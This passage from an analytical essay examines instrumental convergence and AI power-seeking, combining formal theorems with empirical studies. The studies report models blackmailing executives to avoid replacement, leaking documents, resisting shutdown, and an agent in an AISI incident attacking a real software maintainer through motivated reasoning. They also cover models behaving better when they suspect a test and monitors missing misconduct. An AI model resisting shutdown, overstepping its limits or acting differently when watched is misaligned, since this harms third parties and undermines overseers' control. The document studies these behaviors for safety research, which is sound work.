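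In the household robot example, the rewards are 0.6 for Off, 0.2 for Hall and 0.9 for Garden, and γ is 0.9. A planner that knows the map can calculate that Garden is worth the trip through Hall. A learner that starts with no knowledge might try each move from Dock once and then repeat whichever gave the larger immediate reward. That learner will keep switching itself off and never discover why staying on would be useful, even though it has the same starting state and reward function as the planner.

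With only four states, a little more exploration would be enough to find Garden. It may not be enough in larger environments, just as the early learning algorithm couldn't leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a trained system's behavior depends on its policy, the environment and the starting state together. Better training can therefore change the system's behavior even if the environment and starting state stay the same.

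The critic concluded that because developers choose the rewards while a system is becoming intelligent, they might be able to produce systems that are very capable in some ways but lack what large-scale ambition requires. Networks might also be better at learning to follow rules than to pursue outcomes, in which case many reward functions would produce well-behaved systems without convergent instrumental goals.

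Turner agreed that the path of training matters, but thought his theorems could still help predict what a very intelligent system would avoid. Given a randomly chosen goal, people can usually think of a better way for an agent to pursue it than shutting down, so a smarter system should be able to as well. This argument is reasonable for a system that already plans towards its goal, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a system. Developers who reward long-term planning may make one more likely.

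### Attempts that have no chance of success

Carlsmith assumes that a system has a reasonable idea of its chances. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, considers what might happen if it doesn't. He argues that training could give models a tendency to seek power whether or not power is useful. The tendency could come from reinforcement learning, or from "persona selection", the process by which training brings out one of the many characters a model can imitate. Models may also be excellent at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether such a task would advance a larger plan. They could then carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of success.

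Suppose a system plans five hacks, each with a 95 percent chance of success, followed by an attempt to hold on to power, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The whole plan succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the system completes all five hacks about 77 percent of the time. The hacks could do serious damage even if the system never gains lasting power.

With a default of 0.5, a system that knew these odds and wanted power only as a means would not try. There are at least three ways it might try anyway:

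- It misjudges its chances. If it assumes that the last step is as easy as the others, it will estimate a 74 percent chance of success, which is above the threshold.
- It values the attempt for its own sake. If making the attempt is worth an extra 0.6 whether or not it works, failure is worth 0.6, which is better than the default.
- It doesn't compare its options at all, and seeks power out of a habit it acquired in training.

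Only the first of these involves a mistake about what is useful. Carlsmith's threshold still describes how that system chooses, with its own estimate in place of the true probability. The threshold also applies in the second case, but there the system seeks power at least partly for its own sake. A habit of the third kind would be closer to a drive in the everyday sense than anything on Omohundro's list, because it could persist even when it worked against the system's goals.

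Taylor's three scenarios help to show that misguided power-seeking is possible, but not how common it would be. Finding that out requires experiments on real models. If he is right, though, power-seeking can be dangerous before systems are capable enough to succeed at it. He expects a period of vulnerability when models can already do harm but can't yet tell that their plans are hopeless, before rational power-seeking becomes a serious risk.

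Making the default more attractive, by raising its value to 0.9, would deter the system that estimates a 74 percent chance. It would also deter the one that enjoys the attempt, if that system knew the true odds. It would not deter a system that acts out of habit. Taylor recommends paying more attention to what Carlsmith calls option control, which means shaping what a system is able to do. If a model can't reach the computers it would need to hack, it can't carry out the plan, even if it misjudges its chances.

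## How deployment conditions change instrumental behavior

Developers can change a model's deployment context without changing the model, for example by cutting it off from the computers it would need to hack. Moving a model from training into use also changes its context, giving it new tools, new users, and sometimes its first chance to avoid being switched off. If instrumental behavior depends on the starting situation, the same model could behave well in one setting and badly in another without any change in its goals.

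### A shutdown choice that training never covered

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a theorem about a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation. The 2021 theorems count every rearrangement of an agent's rewards, although training rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar count only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, and they call these goals the training-compatible goal set.

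More than one goal usually fits an agent's training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

To see how the theorem works, suppose developers train the household robot in a test apartment and then place it at the door of a house it has never seen. It can switch itself off, or enter any of four rooms and stay there. Training never covered these five outcomes, so swapping the rewards a goal assigns to them doesn't change how well the goal fits the training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, it gives shutdown a higher reward than any room. Swapping that reward with a room's reward produces a goal that makes entering that room the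 best choice. Each goal that makes shutdown best therefore has four counterparts that make staying on best. Different swaps never produce the same counterpart, so at least four-fifths of the goals compatible with the training make the robot avoid shutdown.

In general, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of new states that the agent can reach, can keep returning to, and would visit more than once in total after discounting. A room three moves away counts only if γ is above about 0.62, so more rooms count for a more patient robot. The method applies Turner and Tadepalli's swapping argument to a smaller set of goals.

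The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and every compatible goal is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- The agent is patient, there are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- Shutdown is new to the agent, and from its new situation it can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because shutdown gives its reward only once in this model, while a room gives its reward at every step. If every room had a negative reward, the losses from staying on would add up, and shutdown could easily be better. With positive rewards, giving a reward only once puts shutdown at a large disadvantage. If γ is 0.9 and all five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for only one goal in 50,000. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as Off did for the household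 robot, it would be best for one goal in five, which is exactly the theorem's limit.

The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is the hardest to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. The agent there carried over a simple pattern that had worked before, rather than assigning arbitrary values to unfamiliar positions. A robot that learned in the apartment to switch off when asked might likewise do so in the house, but the theorem treats such a goal as no more likely than any rearrangement of it. Thorstad's complaint that upbringing doesn't assign values at random therefore still applies, though to fewer goals.

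The result is still useful for thinking about deployment because it shows what the prediction depends on. If the house has only one room, the guarantee falls from four-fifths to a half. Training the robot on shutdown choices would have ruled out some of the goals counted in the argument.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another way behavior can change after training. A system with misaligned goals might behave well only while it expects people to penalize bad behavior, then seek power more directly once it notices that training is over. Its behavior would change even in a familiar situation if it came to believe that nobody was checking. Krakovna and Kramar's agent doesn't have to notice anything, because the change comes from meeting a choice that its training left open.

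### Separating the threat from the goal

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported tests of 16 models, each acting as an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant could send messages without approval. In one scenario its inbox contained compromising information about an executive, and in another a rival firm asked it for secret documents.

The researchers varied two conditions separately. To create a goal conflict, they assigned the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and had the company move in a different direction. To create a threat, they included emails revealing that the company would replace the model that day. They ran each model 100 times per condition. These are the results for six of them:

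| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat alone | Leaking documents, with conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

In control runs with neither a conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick was the only model to leak information, which it did once. The models still had the same access and the same damaging information, so opportunity alone was not enough. This doesn't refute the fixed-drive view, since a drive towards self-protection wouldn't affect behavior when nobody threatens the agent.

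In the condition with a threat alone, the emails described the replacement as a better-performing model with the same goals. Bostrom argued that an agent has less reason to protect itself if something else will keep pursuing its goals. GPT-4.1's behavior fits this reasoning well. It blackmailed the executive in most runs when the replacement would have worked against its goal, and never when the replacement shared its goals. It also leaked documents in nearly every run when its own survival was not at stake. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also gave the model no explicit goal in the threat-alone condition.

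Claude Opus 4 is an exception, because it blackmailed in 86 percent of runs even when its successor had the same goals. Anthropic found that some models in such runs barely considered the replacement, some doubted that it shared their goals, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. A model that doubts its successor's goals still has an instrumental reason to avoid being replaced, while one that values survival in itself doesn't need such a reason. Letting the model inspect the replacement's goals before it acts would help distinguish these motives.

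Anthropic also held the leaking scenario fixed and gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs. Each goal conflicted with the company's plans, and the rival firm claimed to share it. Leaking would therefore serve every goal, which makes this close to a direct test of convergence. The model leaked documents at least occasionally with all eight goals, and at almost the same rate whether its goal was to serve American interests (57 percent) or to share benefits globally (60 percent). But the rate was 84 percent for a goal about individual autonomy and 2 percent for one about putting ethical principles first, a difference that the usefulness of leaking does not predict by itself.

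The high rates also depend on the options the researchers left open. They adjusted the prompts to make misconduct more likely in two Claude models, and they removed milder ways to object, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. The models generally preferred ethical means when they had them. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage or disclose confidential material reduced the misconduct but did not come close to ending it. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models did when harm was the only way to succeed, but they are poor evidence of how often the models would cause harm in an ordinary office.

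### Shutdown before and after the task

In a simpler experiment, Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the three most capable of the thirteen models, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

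When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67 percent. An instruction giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition:

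| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after the developers wipe it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task | 100% |

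The 7 percent figure overstates how common resistance was. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately requesting the next task as noncompliance, including saving results or submitting answers early. Some attempts to comply may also have been counted, because the model sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by taking no action. The improved instructions corrected that mistake and also clarified what took priority, so part of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may be unrelated to a conflict between goals. The same instructions produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in the same environment, so the exact wording mattered.

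The last two rows test whether the models have a drive to survive. If Gemini valued its own continuation, it should have resisted being wiped more than an ordinary shutdown, and finishing the math problems should not have made shutdown acceptable. Neither prediction held. The last row is best compared with the second, because both include an instruction to shut down. Compliance rose from 84 to 100 percent when shutdown no longer interfered with the task.

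This is what the state-relative view predicts, but Google DeepMind favors the explanation that the model couldn't tell which of its instructions mattered more. A commenter on the post objected that the model recognized that staying on would help with its task but gave that reason less weight than a clear instruction. Developers can't list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, and the commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

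One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. A model shows the narrow kind if it resists shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task. It shows the general kind if training has left it with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following could explain everything in the experiment. The reader answered that the general kind was just the same reasoning applied to more tasks and circumstances.

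Their disagreement closely resembles the one between the state-relative and fixed-drive views, and the results favor the narrow account for these models. The results don't show whether Gemini was reasoning about means or just trying to obey the instruction it received first. A researcher could test this by keeping the instructions the same and changing how shutdown would affect the task, perhaps by telling the model that another copy will finish the problems. Resistance should then fall if it is a means to getting the problems solved, but not if the model is just following its own instructions literally. Gemini's written reasoning somewhat supports the first explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress.

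### Role-play and the wording of the prompt

A scenario in which an assistant discovers a secret about the executive who is about to replace it resembles the plot of a thriller. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, so a model might produce blackmail because it fits the story. To distinguish role-play from instrumental reasoning, researchers would need to vary either the dramatic cues or the model's reasons to act while holding the other constant.

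Most of the available tests of wording change both the hints a model gets about what to do and its motives. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the self-preservation in Anthropic's study depended on one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The line concerned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. It can be read as an obvious hint about what to do, but it also gave the model a reason to stay on, so removing it takes away both the hint and the motive. Walls concluded that one careless line in a real prompt could drastically change a model's behavior, which holds whether the line acted as a hint or a motive.

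A Google DeepMind study from March 2026 has the same ambiguity. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the researchers found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. Emphasizing the goal makes failure seem worse to an agent that weighs consequences, but it also gives a role-playing model a cue about what character to play.

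Fortune also describes experiments led by Dawn Song at Berkeley in which models acted to protect another AI model from shutdown. The models had an unrelated task, and the prompt never mentioned protecting the other model. They learned about their relationship with it from documents they read during the task. Emphasis in the prompt therefore can't explain every case, though a document can suggest a story just as a prompt can. Protecting the other model also doesn't seem to be a means to the task, unless that model could help with it.

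Anthropic's 2025 study included a test that bears more directly on role-play. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and asked it to consider which before acting. Over 500 runs with a threat of replacement, the results were as follows:

| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
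| It was in a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not stated |

The model blackmailed people less than one-eighth as often when it concluded that the scenario was artificial. This is a good reason to doubt the simplest role-play explanation, because a model that blackmailed people only because it took the scenario for a game should have done so more often in those cases. The result also fits the worry that a system may behave better when it thinks people are testing it.

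However, the researchers didn't control whether the model concluded that the scenario was real. Something else in a run might have led it both to say so and to commit blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A stronger test would give the model evidence that the scenario is real and measure whether its behavior changes.

### When evidence about the target made no difference

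The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such a test after one of its own evaluations went wrong. According to its *Incident Report* (August 2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The models had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of 43 runs.

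The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and used fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The options open to the models contributed to this. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. AISI said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. An agent with an easy, permitted route to the data would have had much less reason to look for another.

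Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulator with no internet connection. They stopped the record just before the model submitted its malicious code, then produced the kind of summary long-running agents use to keep track of earlier work. The original summary had misleadingly described real people as simulated, so they first corrected this. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue 25 times for each number of clarifications, and separately asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

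After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model therefore responded strongly to a prohibition but did not respond to evidence about whom it would hurt. An agent that didn't care about harming people might ignore that evidence. But the clarifications also indicated that the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, in which case the attack would probably not have led to the protected data. An agent that chose its means carefully should have abandoned the attack for that reason alone. The model's persistence looks more like the misguided instrumental reasoning that Taylor describes.

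Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions because they allowed it to carry on. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer wasn't real, though many human programmers use such assistants. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended one. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

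The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them complete tasks. If so, the models would be persisting out of habit, without judging afresh whether persisting was useful. The researchers call their evidence indirect because they had little information about how the developers trained the models. Testing the explanation would require two versions of one model, trained in the same way except that only one was rewarded for completing tasks by invalid reasoning. Any difference in how the two behaved in the same situation would then come from the habit.

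### Starting in the middle of an attack

The replay began at an unusual starting state, since the model had already prepared its attack and was about to carry it out. To see whether the behavior was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by legitimate means. The researchers recorded how often a model went on to try to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it held back:

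| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
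| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met obstacles or expected to, so its record might be worse where attacks are easier. Mythos 5 also gave up mainly when a route seemed closed, which shows that it was responding to results rather than repeating a habit. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back when they expected to fail, as Carlsmith's threshold would predict.

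The replay is an easier setting of this kind because the hardest preparations were already complete. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, even in conditions where it stated, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. This fits instrumental reasoning from a different starting state, since finishing a prepared attack takes less work than starting one.

This explanation fits Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less well. In the new challenges they almost never attempted a delivery, mainly because they judged it to be wrong or outside their task, and being close to success doesn't make an attack on an outsider any less wrong. Yet both frequently continued in the replay. More likely, they took the earlier steps in the summary as a sign that the attack was acceptable, or simply carried on with what they appeared to be doing. The two experiments used different scenarios, and the replay counted preparing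 an attack as well as attempting one, so the size of the gap between their results is uncertain.

A version of the replay could separate persistence from instrumental reasoning by attributing the earlier steps to someone else. The attack would be just as close to completion and just as useful, but the model would not be continuing its own work. If far fewer runs ended in an attack, persistence would explain much of the original result.

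Differences in training also matter when the situation stays the same, so the starting state alone isn't enough to predict behavior. On the same 100 challenges, Mythos 5's rate was 60 percent and Mythos 5.1's was 0.3 percent. In separate tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem.

### Models that suspect a test

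The low rates for the newest Claude models may partly reflect their ability to recognize tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2 percent of the new challenges. Later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so they can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

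Suspecting a simulation can have the opposite effect. A model that thinks its target is imaginary may see no harm in attacking it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate might overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay for this reason, but they point out that its attacks were outside the scope of its task even in a simulation.

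A model's knowledge that it was being tested can therefore explain either good or bad behavior, depending on what the model thought the test was for. To measure the effect, researchers would need to run the same model in the same situation and change only its grounds for suspicion. The replay did this with Mythos 5's grounds for believing the target was simulated, and the model's behavior didn't change. Neither the 2025 blackmail study nor the comparison of newer Claude models did this for suspicion of an alignment evaluation, because both relied on suspicions the researchers didn't control.

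A model's belief about whether it is in a simulation can be wrong either way. OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, even though the work there was real. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A later search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, found no other cases as severe.

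These mistaken beliefs make oversight harder because some monitors rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as a legitimate part of the exercise.
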